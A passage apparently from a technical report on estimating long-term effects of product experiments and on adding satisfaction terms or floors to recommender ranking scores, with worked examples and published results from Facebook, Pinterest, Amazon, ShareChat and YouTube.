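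Changes in size are much more common. When Pinterest tested badges (the small markers that signal something new), daily users rose by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. Effects can also grow. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, only about 28% of it is present on day fourteen.

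In an experiment that ran for more than a year, Facebook sent people fewer notifications, keeping only the relevant ones. Sigerson and colleagues, citing an account by Meta's analytics team, report that time spent fell at first but after a year was higher than in the control group. A team judging the change on two weeks of time spent would have rejected it. A plausible reason for the reversal is that each notification brings some people back that day, but people who receive many irrelevant ones learn to ignore the rest.

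An engineering post by Meta (2022) describes a separate change on Instagram. The old system sent the notifications that people were most likely to click, including many to people who would have opened the app anyway. The new one estimated how much activity each notification would add. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. This is weaker evidence than the Facebook test for waiting out an early loss, since Instagram didn't have one.

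### Long holdbacks

The most direct way to measure a slow effect is a holdback that lasts for months or years. In the checkout example, a one-year holdback would compare 80% with 79%, which requires about 26,000 customers in each group instead of 600,000. The longer test helps here because the effect grows over time, whereas extra days add little precision when an effect is constant.

At least seven platforms sometimes test a single feature for three months or more, and Airbnb's pricing experiments typically last four months. The longer a test runs, the longer engineers must maintain the old version and, if the change is good, the longer the people held back go without it. Some users also switch groups when they clear their cookies or change devices, which makes the groups more alike and the measured effect smaller.

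Another difficulty is that the product keeps changing. Many firms add each new launch to the treatment group but leave the holdback unchanged. The comparison then measures the combined effect of all the launches, so it doesn't identify which one caused the harm.

### Comparing users with different exposure

Google researchers developed a quicker method while studying how people learn to ignore advertisements. It compares users who have had a change for different lengths of time. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, suggest using it for other habits too. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, explain the method using three randomly chosen groups. The click figures below are invented for illustration.

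| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Clicks per user in week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old version | Old version | 10.0 |
| B | New version | New version | 10.2 |
| C | Old version | New version | 10.5 |

People new to the change click 0.5 times more than the control group. Groups B and C see the same version in the same week and differ only in experience, so the gap of −0.3 between them measures the effect of a week's learning. In a longer test, another group switches each week, and analysts fit a curve to the successive gaps and extend it to estimate where the effect will settle.

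Splitting users into so many groups makes each one small. Sadeghi and colleagues, at Microsoft, propose an alternative that needs only the two groups of an ordinary test:

learning by week t = (T_t − T_1) − (C_t − C_1)

T and C are the average results for the treatment and control groups in each week. In a simulated fourteen-day test, this formula estimated the learning effect with about half the standard error of the staggered design. However, it attributes every change in the treatment effect to learning. If a new button is more useful at weekends, for example, the formula will count the weekend rise as learning.

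A Microsoft experiment shows why it matters whether an effect grows or shrinks as users learn. On the msn.com homepage, a button that opened the Outlook website was replaced with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the page rose by 4.7%, and clicks on the button by 28%. But the gain shrank day by day, and the analysts concluded that people were clicking repeatedly because the button no longer did what they expected. Microsoft stopped the test early, whereas a firm that counted clicks as satisfaction would have launched the change.

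### Counting the people who leave

Comparisons of clicks per active user exclude people who have left. If 100 users remain active in the control group and 90 in the treatment group, and each clicks once, the effect per active user is zero, although total clicks are 10% lower in the treatment group.

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, address this for streaming services. Their example is a service that inserts an advertisement between streams. Viewers click at first because the advertisement is new, then learn to ignore it, and some grow tired of the interruptions and leave. The researchers, at Huawei, estimate two quantities from the same test. One is the eventual effect on clicks per active user. The other is the change in remaining lifetime value:

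sum over all future days of [m_T(t) × S_T(t) − m_C(t) × S_C(t)]

Here m is clicks per active user after t days of exposure, S is the share of users still active, and T and C again mark the treatment and control groups. Because users enter the test on different days, several entry-day groups reach any given length of exposure. The method averages their results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It then fits exponential curves to clicks and to the share still active, extends the curves past the end of the test, and adds up the differences.

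To check the method, Simionato and colleagues added artificial effects of known size to fourteen days of real click data from 41,768 users. Averaging across groups produced confidence intervals half as wide as those from Google's staggered design. In simulations of the advertising example, an ordinary analysis of the first week gave an average effect of +0.32, and the estimated long-run effect per active user was 0.02. A firm relying on either figure would have kept the advertisement, although the change in remaining lifetime value was −0.70.

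The check favoured the method because the artificial effects followed the same kind of exponential curve it fits. Real subscribers may leave in a wave when their annual plans come up for renewal, and a curve fitted to two weeks of data could not predict that.

### When fewer departures are a bad sign

Even a correctly measured fall in departures can mislead. Shichao Ma, a researcher at Yelp, shows how in a theoretical model. In Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, the same number of people join in every period, and each user's chance of leaving is

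(1 − q)(1 − e)

where q is the quality of the recommendations that the user receives and e is loyalty for reasons the firm can't observe. The number of users of each type settles where arrivals equal departures.

In Ma's example, half of the newcomers are well served, with a quality of 0.75, and half are poorly served, with 0.25. A new algorithm raises quality for the poorly served to 0.44 and lowers it for the well served to 0.70. Working through the model gives these results, with the number of users expressed as a multiple of one period's arrivals:

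| | Old algorithm | First period of the new one | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Share of users leaving per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Number of users | 7.11 | 7.14 | 6.86 |

A one-period test correctly shows better recommendations and fewer departures, but the loss among well-served users accumulates too slowly to appear in it. These users make up three-quarters of all users because they stay so long, and the most loyal of them now stay for about 13.5 periods on average, down from 16. Poorly served users come and go quickly, so the benefit of keeping them longer appears almost at once. The total therefore stays above its old level for six periods before falling below it.

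In every case where Ma's model produces such a reversal, the proportional gain in quality for poorly served customers is more than nine times the proportional loss for well-served ones. The model uses no Yelp data and doesn't show how often real firms make changes with such uneven effects. But it gives a shop reason to look separately at its longest-standing customers when a change pleases occasional visitors and slightly annoys regulars.

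### The surrogate index

When a firm cannot wait a year, it can try to predict the year's result from what it sees in the first weeks. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out when this works. The firm first takes past customers whose long-term outcome Y it already knows, and learns to predict Y from early measurements S and from characteristics X recorded before the test. It then applies the prediction to everyone in the new test and compares the averages:

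index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], learned from past customers

estimated effect = average index under the new version − average index under the old version

E means the expected value. If past customers with one extra order in their first two weeks went on to yield $30 more over the year, and a change produces two extra orders per 100 customers, the estimated effect is 0.02 × $30, or $0.60 per customer.

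With random assignment, two assumptions remain. Surrogacy requires that the change affect the long-term outcome only through the early measurements, so that two customers with the same S and X have the same expected long-term outcome whichever version they saw. Comparability requires that the old relationship between the early measurements and the long-term outcome still hold in the new test.

A hidden fee breaks the first assumption. Suppose a ticket shop moves its booking fee from the first page to the last step. The two extra orders per 100 customers come from people who had already entered their details and paid rather than start again elsewhere. Some of them resent the fee and don't come back. In the two-week log, their orders look the same as those of customers who saw the fee from the start, so the index values each at the usual $30. If the resentment costs the shop an average of $1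 per customer, the true effect is a loss of $0.40 per customer, but the index shows a gain of $0.60.

Athey and colleagues derive limits on this error. If the part of the effect that bypasses the early measurements is at most c, in either direction, the true effect lies within c of the estimate. So the ticket shop can trust its $0.60 gain only if it has good reason to believe the unrecorded harm is below $0.60 per customer.

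Measuring more outcomes early can reduce the harm that goes unrecorded. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. An index based on clicks alone would overrate the advertisement, and adding time spent on the advertised site would probably reduce the error. For a hidden fee, complaints, refund requests and answers to a trust survey would be useful additions. Even a firm that cares only about revenue therefore has a reason to collect satisfaction signals.

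A firm's own efforts can break comparability. One expert at the workshop described a team that finds that users active on day seven tend to be active on day sixty, and starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day sixty as it did before. Historical correlations can also exaggerate the effect of extra use on retention, because people with more free time both use a service more and stay longer. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that the resulting error can hide a fall in retention when engagement rises. In Pandora's 21-month test of advertising, predictions from historical data sometimes had the wrong sign.

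The usual theory also fits most product changes poorly. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) points out that earlier work on surrogates dealt with short treatments, such as a job training course. But a hidden fee stays in place after the test, so customers face it again at every purchase.

### How well the index has predicted

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job training programme in Riverside, California, where a randomised trial had followed people for nine years. The programme raised average employment over that time by 6.4 percentage points. An index built from the first six quarters, using data from three other places to learn how early outcomes relate to long-term employment, gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Averaging the effect over those six quarters gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the early gains faded. With only one quarter of data, the index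 gave 1.1 points, so the early window has to be long enough.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran the largest published check of the surrogate index at an online firm, using tests from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, they predicted results at 63 days from the first 14 days of data and compared the predictions with the actual results.

| Measure | Result |
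|---|---|
| Statistical conclusions that agreed | About 95% |
| Launches chosen by the index that the 63-day result supported | 79% |
| Launches supported by the 63-day result that the index found | 65% |
| Launches chosen by the index that proved significantly harmful | None |

The 95% agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so much of the agreement was that there was no significant effect. The outcome was also averaged over all 63 days, including the 14 used for prediction. The absence of harmful launches is more reassuring, but these were tests of personalisation algorithms and provide little evidence about fees or prices, where reversals are more likely.

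Two further checks cover longer periods. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from the index were indistinguishable from the actual effect on 18-month revenue once there was one month of data. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (2023), Bernard, Lee and Wang compared the method with nine long trials in development economics and found that its estimates tended to be too low.

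*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) shows that checking an index against the outcomes that have already arrived often fails to reveal that the index is wrong. In data from a retailer's email experiment with 64,000 customers, the index was off by about 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value only 7% of the time. A statistical check for the problem detected it in just 11% of trials. The same kind of check did detect the error in an advertising data set of 14 million users, so a mid-sized shop is more likely to miss it than a very large platform.

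Chen recommends starting from customers whose outcomes are already known and using predictions only to reduce the noise:

estimate = effect among known outcomes + λ × (predicted effect among everyone − predicted effect among the same known customers)

The weight λ is larger when the predictions are better. If the customers with known outcomes are a random sample, prediction errors cancel out on average, because they appear in both terms inside the brackets. The method suits outcomes that take weeks, because the outcomes of the first people to enter the test are known before the firm must decide. It cannot help when customers leave over several years, because no outcomes are known by then.

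Many of the workshop's experts preferred to use the early effect on the long-term measure itself, sometimes multiplied by a factor learned from past tests, rather than an elaborate index. They found this method hard to beat and easy to explain to the people who approve launches. It performs poorly for rare purchases such as travel, and when engagement and revenue move in opposite directions. In those cases, a firm needs at least a few long experiments on the same kind of change, because a factor learned from notification tests may be badly wrong when applied to a fee.

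## Adding a satisfaction term to the score

The simplest way to make a system act on a satisfaction signal is to add the signal to the score that the system maximises:

score = R + wS

Here R is the revenue that the firm's models predict from showing an item or a version of a page, S is the predicted satisfaction signal, and w is a weight that the firm chooses. The weight works as an exchange rate, so at w = 0.5 the system will give up as much as 50 cents of predicted revenue for one more unit of S. Many large platforms already rank by a weighted sum of this kind, so adding the term is a small change to the code. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) cites public accounts that Facebook and TikTok rank this way.

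Suppose a shop can show three versions of a page. Its models predict revenue in dollars per visit and satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | R | S | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.40 | **2.60** |
| B | 1.10 | 0.70 | 1.24 | **1.45** | 2.50 |
| C | 1.20 | 0.40 | **1.28** | 1.40 | 2.00 |

Moving from C to B costs $0.10 and gains 0.30 units of satisfaction, so it raises the score when w exceeds 0.10/0.30, or 1/3. Moving from B to A also costs $0.10 but gains only 0.10 units, so it raises the score only when w exceeds 1. C therefore scores highest when w is below 1/3, B when w is between 1/3 and 1, and A when w is above 1. Changing w within one of these ranges has no effect, so a firm could double it from 0.4 to 0.8 and every visitor would still see B.

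### The Pareto frontier

None of the three versions beats another on both measures. A fourth version, D, with revenue of 1.05 and satisfaction of 0.60, would be worse than B on both, so no positive weight could give it the highest score. The original three form the Pareto frontier, the set of options that can't be improved on one measure without a loss on the other.

Changing w only moves the choice along the frontier. A better prediction model or page design can add a point beyond it, such as a version with revenue of 1.15 and satisfaction of 0.75, which beats B on both measures. Shopee's more accurate ranking model similarly improved both revenue and user experience. Engineers can tell a better frontier from a move along the old one by running each system at many weights and comparing the curves. *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (2026) plots such curves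 for two ranking models, using prediction accuracy for two kinds of behaviour as the axes.

A weighted sum can also miss parts of the frontier. Version E has revenue of 1.14 and satisfaction of 0.55. It earns more than B and has higher satisfaction than C, so it belongs on the frontier. But at w = 1/3, where B and C tie at 1.333, E scores only 1.323, and at every other weight B or C beats it by more. Jeunen and colleagues state that a weighted sum can reach every point only if the frontier is convex, meaning that it has no dents. A satisfaction floor of 0.55 would select E, which is one reason to prefer a floor. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a test on about a million users in which a method with an explicit target raised the share of streams going to a chosen set of content by 5.44%, against 3.60% for a weighted average.

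### Putting the terms on one scale

A weight's meaning depends on the units of the terms. If the shop starts recording satisfaction from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, it must divide w by 100 to keep the same ranking.

The spread of each term matters more than its average, because adding the same amount to every candidate changes nothing. Engineers therefore often rescale each term before weighting it. One method subtracts the term's historical mean and divides by its standard deviation. Another, min-max scaling, uses the lowest and highest values in a batch:

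scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

If predicted click rates in a batch range from 1% to 5%, an advertisement at 3% gets a scaled value of 0.5. If the batch also includes an advertisement at 21%, that value falls to 0.1. A single outlier can shrink the scaled differences among all the other candidates.

Each weight multiplies a predicted probability, so rare events need large weights to count. According to Social Media Today, the weights that X published in August 2026 were −234 for a report, −59 for a mute, −43 for a tap on "not interested" and −31 for a block. X has since changed them. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gives −55.72 for "not interested" in December, against 0.708 for a like. At those weights, a one-in-a-thousand chance of "not interested" subtracts 0.056 points, about what an 8% chance of a like adds. An outsider who sees only the weights can't tell how much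 each term affects the feed.

### Choosing the weight

The oldest method is for managers to choose the weights. At Pinterest, a leadership team drawn from several departments traditionally set the weights for ranking advertisements, and used the same ones for everyone in every season. The advantage is that somebody can state the trade-off and defend it.

Firms can also try a grid of values in A/B tests. For the three page versions above, a firm could test w = 0.2, 0.5 and 2, see all three outcomes and choose the one it preferred. This becomes impractical when the score has many terms. The formula at ShareChat, an Indian social media company, combines predictions of nine kinds of behaviour, so ten candidate values for each weight would make a billion combinations. A platform running 100,000 tests a year would need ten thousand years to try them all. ShareChat instead searched past data for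 weights that correlated with retention, then adjusted them by hand over several rounds of A/B tests. YouTube used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose each new setting to try.

The third method is to learn the weights from an experiment that varies them at random. Jeunen and colleagues gave 4.5 million ShareChat users randomly drawn weights and logged their behaviour for three weeks. To estimate how some new rule for choosing weights would have performed, they reweighted the log:

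estimated result = average of (probability of these weights under the new rule / probability under the random rule) × outcome

If the new rule would pick a setting three times as often as the random draw did, each user who had that setting counts three times. Researchers use the same principle to correct surveys for uneven response.

Choosing the weights with the highest estimate tends to favour weights that scored well by chance, so Jeunen and colleagues maximised a cautious lower limit on the estimate instead. Even so, when they used retained users as the outcome, the margin of error extended to an improvement of 300%, which no ranking change could plausibly deliver. They switched to a combination of less noisy measures that had agreed with long-term results in past A/B tests.

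They then compared the learned weights with the hand-tuned ones for two weeks on each of two short-video platforms. On the first, with 6.4 million users, there was no detectable effect on retention (95% confidence interval −0.05% to +0.07%), though the number of heavy users rose slightly. The hand-tuned weights there had evidently left little room for improvement. On the second, with 10 million users, retention rose by between 0.01% and 0.25%. *UMRE* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for automatic methods over weights set by how rare each action is, but its online tests measured likes, follows, shares and comments rather than retention.

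An algorithm that learns the weights still needs a final outcome to maximise, and it will weight satisfaction only as far as satisfaction contributes to that outcome. If that outcome is the firm's revenue over a year, the learned weight can correct the firm's short-sightedness, but it will never make the firm sacrifice any of that year's revenue for its users' benefit. Amazon's system is an example.

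### Amazon's search pages

A program called a page template ranker arranges Amazon's search results pages, which mix ordinary products with themed strips such as "Trending Now". *Design and Evaluation of Whole-Page Experience Optimization for E-commerce Search* (Lahiri, Jumde and colleagues, 2026) added a satisfaction term to the ranker's score, alongside revenue and, on desktop computers, the chance that the shopper does not abandon the page.

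Their signal is brand match. When someone searches for "Nike shoes", it measures how much of the page shows Nike products, counting larger items more. It scores the top (positions 1 to 8), middle (9 to 16) and bottom of the page separately, then takes a weighted average of the three.

Lahiri and colleagues tried two sets of region weights. The first follows clicks, giving 0.60 to the top, 0.25 to the middle and 0.15 to the bottom. The second comes from a causal model of what shoppers spend over the next twelve weeks. The model in effect compares two similar shoppers who make the same search on the same day from the same area but see pages of different quality. The difference may come from an experiment or from an accident of supply, such as an item being out of stock. In simplified form, the equation is

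later revenue = β × page quality + θ × short-term results + γ × customer history + query effect + location effect + error

The coefficient β is the extra later spending that goes with a better page, after allowing for what the shopper bought and did in the short term. To estimate it, the analysts first subtract the averages for each query and postal area. They then predict both later revenue and page quality from the shopper's history, keep the part of each that the predictions miss, and measure how the unexplained revenue varies with the unexplained quality. This keeps β from merely reflecting that big spenders see different pages.

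The method works only if differences in page quality are as good as random among shoppers with similar histories. Those shoppers may still differ in how keen they are to buy. If the keener ones tend to get better pages, the model overestimates the effect of page quality by including spending that would have happened anyway.

The model attributed almost no later spending to brand matches at the bottom of the page, so the second set of weights is 0.63, 0.37 and 0. The choice can reverse a ranking, as two invented pages show:

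| | Match at top | Match in middle | Match at bottom | Score with click weights | Score with spending weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page 1 | 80% | 40% | 80% | **0.70** | 0.65 |
| Page 2 | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0.66 | **0.73** |

The ranker chooses a layout by Thompson sampling. A separate model for each goal predicts a range of likely values for every layout. The ranker draws one value at random from each range, scales and adds the draws, and shows the layout with the highest total. A layout with little data has a wide range, so its draws are sometimes high enough for it to be shown, much as the bonus in Target's bandit gives uncertain options a chance. Engineers set the weights on the goals from each goal's past mean and variance, so that all the goals contribute comparably to the score. This rule is convenient, but it doesn't ensure that the resulting trade-off is right for shoppers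 or for Amazon.

A one-month worldwide A/B test on phones and computers compared both new versions with a ranker that had no satisfaction term. Lahiri and colleagues report that every difference was statistically significant.

| Change against the control | Click weights | Spending weights |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +0.04% | +0.05% |
| Long-term revenue | −0.001% | +0.005% |
| Click rate on search results | +0.02% | +0.02% |

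Brand match improved by 1.86%, so the term changed what people saw. The revenue gains are harder to interpret because both new versions also had information about how well each strip fits the query, which the control lacked. In offline checks, this information cut the error in predicting revenue by about 6%, and better prediction could account for the whole rise in revenue.

Comparing the two new versions avoids that problem, since they differ only in their region weights. Long-term revenue was 0.006 percentage points higher with the spending weights, or $60 for every million dollars. The test was also shorter than the twelve weeks over which the causal model counts spending, and Lahiri and colleagues don't explain how they measured long-term revenue. If they used the model's estimates, the version whose weights came from that model had an advantage.

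Lahiri and colleagues measure user satisfaction by brand match, weighted by its effect on later spending, without asking shoppers anything. Their measure therefore tracks Amazon's longer-run income, and only indirectly the shopper's welfare. The two often rise together, because people who find what they searched for have reason to return. But when someone who searched for a famous brand would have been happier with a cheaper shoe from another maker, showing that shoe lowers the satisfaction score.

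### Pinterest's advertisements

Pinterest's experiment reveals more about the trade-off, because it changed what the system was rewarded for and reported the losses as well as the gains. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, give the formula that ranks advertisements:

score = P(action the advertiser pays for) × bid + sum of w × P(engagement)

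The sum covers clicks, clicks followed by more than 30 seconds on the advertiser's page, and purchases or other conversions. An advertisement scores zero if its expected revenue falls below a minimum, the reserve price.

Yang and colleagues replaced the hand-set weights with a neural network that selects them for each request, based on the user's profile, past activity and the time of day. To keep the choice manageable, they sorted the weights and the reserve price into three groups and allowed ten values for each, giving 1,000 combinations. On at most 0.5% of requests, the system picked a combination at random and recorded the reward. Training then made the network more likely to select combinations that had produced high rewards in similar circumstances.

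The reward has the same form as the score at the start of this section:

reward = expected revenue + α × P(click) + β × P(long click) + γ × P(conversion)

Yang and colleagues call the last three terms "user value". They tested three rewards: one with revenue alone, a tailored one whose user-value weights depended on the advertiser's aim, and one that added clicks and long clicks with the same weights for every campaign. The results below are changes relative to results with the hand-set weights, for the traffic that the new system controlled.

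| Reward | Revenue | Clicks per impression | Long clicks per impression | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue and tailored user value | −0.16% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |
| Revenue and clicks | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |

Moving from revenue alone to the tailored reward cost 0.39 percentage points of revenue and gained about 10.5 points of clicks, or 0.04 points of revenue per point of clicks. Moving from there to the click-based reward cost another 1.13 points of revenue for only 1.3 more points of clicks, or 0.88 per point. As with the three page versions, the second improvement cost much more per point than the first, here more than 20 times as much. The exact ratio is uncertain because the 0.16% fall in revenue was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A firm that tested only the click-based reward would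 have concluded that pleasing users costs more than 1% of revenue, although most of the gain was available for much less.

The benefit to users is less clear. A click on an advertisement shows interest, but some advertisers pay Pinterest for clicks, so "user value" overlaps with the firm's income. A 30-second stay is better evidence that the advertisement was worth opening. Nobody asked users whether they were glad to have seen it, and the system considered only immediate rewards. The network also learned to put more weight on clicks, and to set a lower reserve price, for people who had clicked a lot before. This suits people who enjoy browsing advertisements, but it would make the problem worse for those who click on impulse and regret it.

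### Terms that do nothing and terms that count twice

A satisfaction term can appear in the formula and have no effect. With w = 0.2, the shop in the first example shows version C to everyone, as it would with no satisfaction term. This can easily happen by accident when the term uses predicted survey answers, which vary much less than real ones. If the predictions are calibrated and correlate at 0.2 with the answers, their spread is a fifth of the spread in the answers. A manager who picks a weight from the difference between a satisfied and a dissatisfied user will then get a fifth of the intended influence. The firm can check for this by ranking the results for a sample of requests with and without the term and counting how often the top results change.

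Double counting is harder to notice. Suppose the satisfaction signal partly repeats what revenue already measures, so that S = kR + U, where U is the part unrelated to revenue. The score becomes

R + wS = (1 + wk)R + wU

With w = 1 and k = 0.5, the satisfaction term raises the weight on revenue by half, so the part of satisfaction that revenue doesn't capture gets a weight of 0.67 relative to revenue, instead of 1. Ratings given only by buyers and signals based on later spending are likely to overlap with revenue in this way.

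When Kuaishou's online shop added measures of engagement to its ranking formula, they overlapped with the purchase term in one version and conflicted with it in another. *STCRank* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-screen product feed that ranked items by a weighted sum of predicted purchases and predicted views. At first, a view meant more than 25 seconds on a product. People who look that long are often about to buy, so the view term largely repeated the purchase term. Lowering the threshold to five seconds raised product page views by 4.87% and purchases by 1.90%. At two seconds, page views rose by 8.99% but purchases fell by 0.49%, presumably because so short a look is a weak sign of interest.

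The shop then added a term for swiping down to the next product, as a sign that people wanted to continue, and purchases fell by 3.22%. The training data caused the drop. In it, 61% of buyers left immediately after buying, compared with 20% of people who viewed a product without buying, so the model learned to associate good products with leaving and ranked them lower. Xia and colleagues removed departures after a purchase from the training data and kept only the first product each person saw. With those corrections, the new term raised page views by 3.60% and purchases by 0.42%. A shop that used time on the site as its satisfaction signal could make the same mistake and penalise products because satisfied customers leave soon after finding them.

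### When the signal stops tracking welfare

Even a signal that tracks welfare well in past data can fail once a system optimises for it. Under Goodhart's law, which Jeunen and colleagues cite, a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it.

Part of the problem is that users see only the top of the ranking, and a signal can correlate strongly with benefit across the whole catalogue but still rank poor videos first. Suppose there are 1,000 videos. For 990 of them, the signal equals the viewer's true benefit, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The other ten have a misleading appeal that gives them a signal of 1.2 and a benefit of 0.1. The correlation between signal and benefit across all 1,000 is about 0.93, yet a ranker that sorts by the signal puts the ten bad videos first. A larger w makes this worse, because revenue and the other terms are then less likely to offset an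 error in S.

People who supply content add to the problem when they learn what the formula rewards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in the code Twitter released in 2023, but warned that publishing a formula can help people game it.

A signal can also cover too little of the user's experience. YouTube's ranker, which Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Learned Ranking Function*, maximises a measure of long-term satisfaction. For each suggestion next to a video, it estimates future satisfaction if the user clicks, then subtracts future satisfaction if the user ignores the suggestions and perhaps finds something elsewhere on YouTube. Removing the subtraction raised the satisfaction credited to those suggestions by 0.2% but lowered satisfaction across YouTube by 0.46%, so a team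 that tracked only the suggestions would have counted the change as a success.

Pinterest's click-based reward had a similar problem, as clicks rose by 11% while the conversion rate fell. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) reports a more troubling case, in which a feed optimised for engagement learned what people hate and showed them more of it.

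Designers can make a signal harder to inflate. *SaFRO* (2026), a system for searching short videos, gives no satisfaction reward when the user rewrites the query, however much they clicked. That rule would have caught the extra searching in Bing's experiment with worse results, but it misses people who give up without typing again. After any such fix, optimisation may still inflate the signal in other ways.

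A firm can also look for the weight at which a signal stops tracking welfare. It raises w in steps and, at each step, takes a second measure of welfare that the ranker doesn't use, such as asking a random sample of people a week later whether they regret what they watched or bought. At low weights, both measures should improve. If the signal keeps rising while the second measure levels off or falls, the weight is too high. This check doesn't work if the firm uses the same questionnaire to train the ranker and to judge it.

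### When the weight drifts

A change to the revenue model can make a well-chosen weight wrong. Suppose the shop in the first example has settled on w = 0.5 and shows version B. Another team then changes the revenue model to count sales over two visits instead of one, which doubles every R. This has the same effect as halving w to 0.25, which is below the threshold of 1/3, so the shop switches to version C and satisfaction drops from 0.70 to 0.40. The revenue team's A/B test would show higher revenue, and the team might credit the new model rather than the lower effective weight.

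At YouTube, Wu and colleagues often had to search for new weights after adding an input or changing a model's structure. One structural change moved a secondary measure by 13.15% with fixed weights, and by 1.46% when the system could update its weights during training.

*ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) directly compared a fixed weight with one that the system recalculated. The researchers altered a model in a way they knew would reduce a secondary measure, a property of the videos shown. The measure fell by 13.40% with the fixed weight and by 2.25% with the recalculated one. Routine retraining typically moves it by 0.8%, so the experiment shows an unusually bad case.

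The recalculation avoids running an A/B test for each candidate weight. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube shows two randomly chosen videos in prominent positions and records how users respond. Software then tries many weights on these pairs. For each weight, it picks the video in each pair that would have scored higher and averages the secondary measure over the winners. Across 100 past A/B tests, this estimate correlated at 0.82 with the measure's actual change in live use. The process repeats regularly, for example daily, and produces separate weights for every experiment, so that a team can't improve the main goal by unknowingly worsening the others.

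To automate this, the engineers specify a required level for each secondary measure, and the software finds the smallest weight that achieves it. If the ranking already meets that level, the weight is zero.

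## Setting a floor on satisfaction

The required level that YouTube's engineers specify is a floor, and when the measure is a satisfaction signal it is a satisfaction floor. Suppose a shop wants as much revenue as it can earn while average satisfaction stays at or above s:

maximise average R, subject to average S ≥ s

The floor may come from managers or a legal duty. It is often easier to choose than a weight, because a goal such as "no worse than last year" gives a value for s but not for w.

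### Finding the weight

The standard technique moves the floor into the score. It combines revenue with any shortfall in satisfaction in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = average R + λ × (average S − s)

Here λ is a non-negative multiplier. The term λs is the same whichever version the shop shows, so for a given λ the shop maximises L by showing the version with the highest R + λS, which is a weighted sum with w = λ.

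It remains to find λ. For any λ, the highest possible L is at least as large as the most the shop can earn within the floor, so the best λ is the one that makes this maximum as low as possible. Each unit of λ changes L by the average S minus s. A small step in the direction that lowers L is therefore

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (s − average S))

where η sets the size of the step. The multiplier rises when satisfaction falls short and declines when satisfaction exceeds the floor. *LWGR* (2026) describes a generative recommender that uses this kind of update during training, which replaces a hand-tuned weight.

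This example uses the three page versions from the previous section, but with lower revenue for B. A earns $1.00 per visit with satisfaction of 0.80, B earns $1.03 with 0.70, and C earns $1.20 with 0.40. The floor is 0.70, λ starts at zero and η is 0.8.

| Round | λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Version shown | Satisfaction | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.03 | **1.20** | C | 0.40 | +0.24 |
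| 2 | 0.24 | 1.19 | 1.20 | **1.30** | C | 0.40 | +0.24 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.38 | 1.37 | **1.39** | C | 0.40 | +0.24 |
| 4 | 0.72 | **1.58** | 1.53 | 1.49 | A | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.64 | **1.51** | 1.48 | 1.46 | A | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 6 | 0.56 | **1.45** | 1.42 | 1.42 | A | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 1.38 | 1.37 | **1.39** | C | 0.40 | +0.24 |

From round 4 the pattern repeats, with three rounds of A for each round of C, and satisfaction averages exactly 0.70. A smaller η would keep λ closer to 0.5, the value at which A and C tie.

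The update also corrects the drift that occurs with fixed weights. If another team doubles every R, λ rises until it fluctuates around 1, and the shop returns to the same mix of A and C.

### Average and per-user floors

B never appears in the table and is not the best choice at any weight, because C beats it whenever λ is below about 0.57 and A beats it whenever λ is above 0.3. But if every user's satisfaction must meet the floor, C is ruled out, and B is the best choice because it earns more than A.

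If only the average must meet the floor, the shop can do better by mixing A and C. When a share p of users sees A, the floor requires

0.80p + 0.40(1 − p) = 0.70

so p is three-quarters, and revenue is 0.75 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.20 = 1.05.

| Floor applies to | Who sees what | Revenue | Average satisfaction | Lowest satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every user | B for everyone | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
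| The average | A for three-quarters, C for one quarter | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The shop earns two cents more per visit by serving a quarter of its users badly, and average satisfaction would look the same under both policies.

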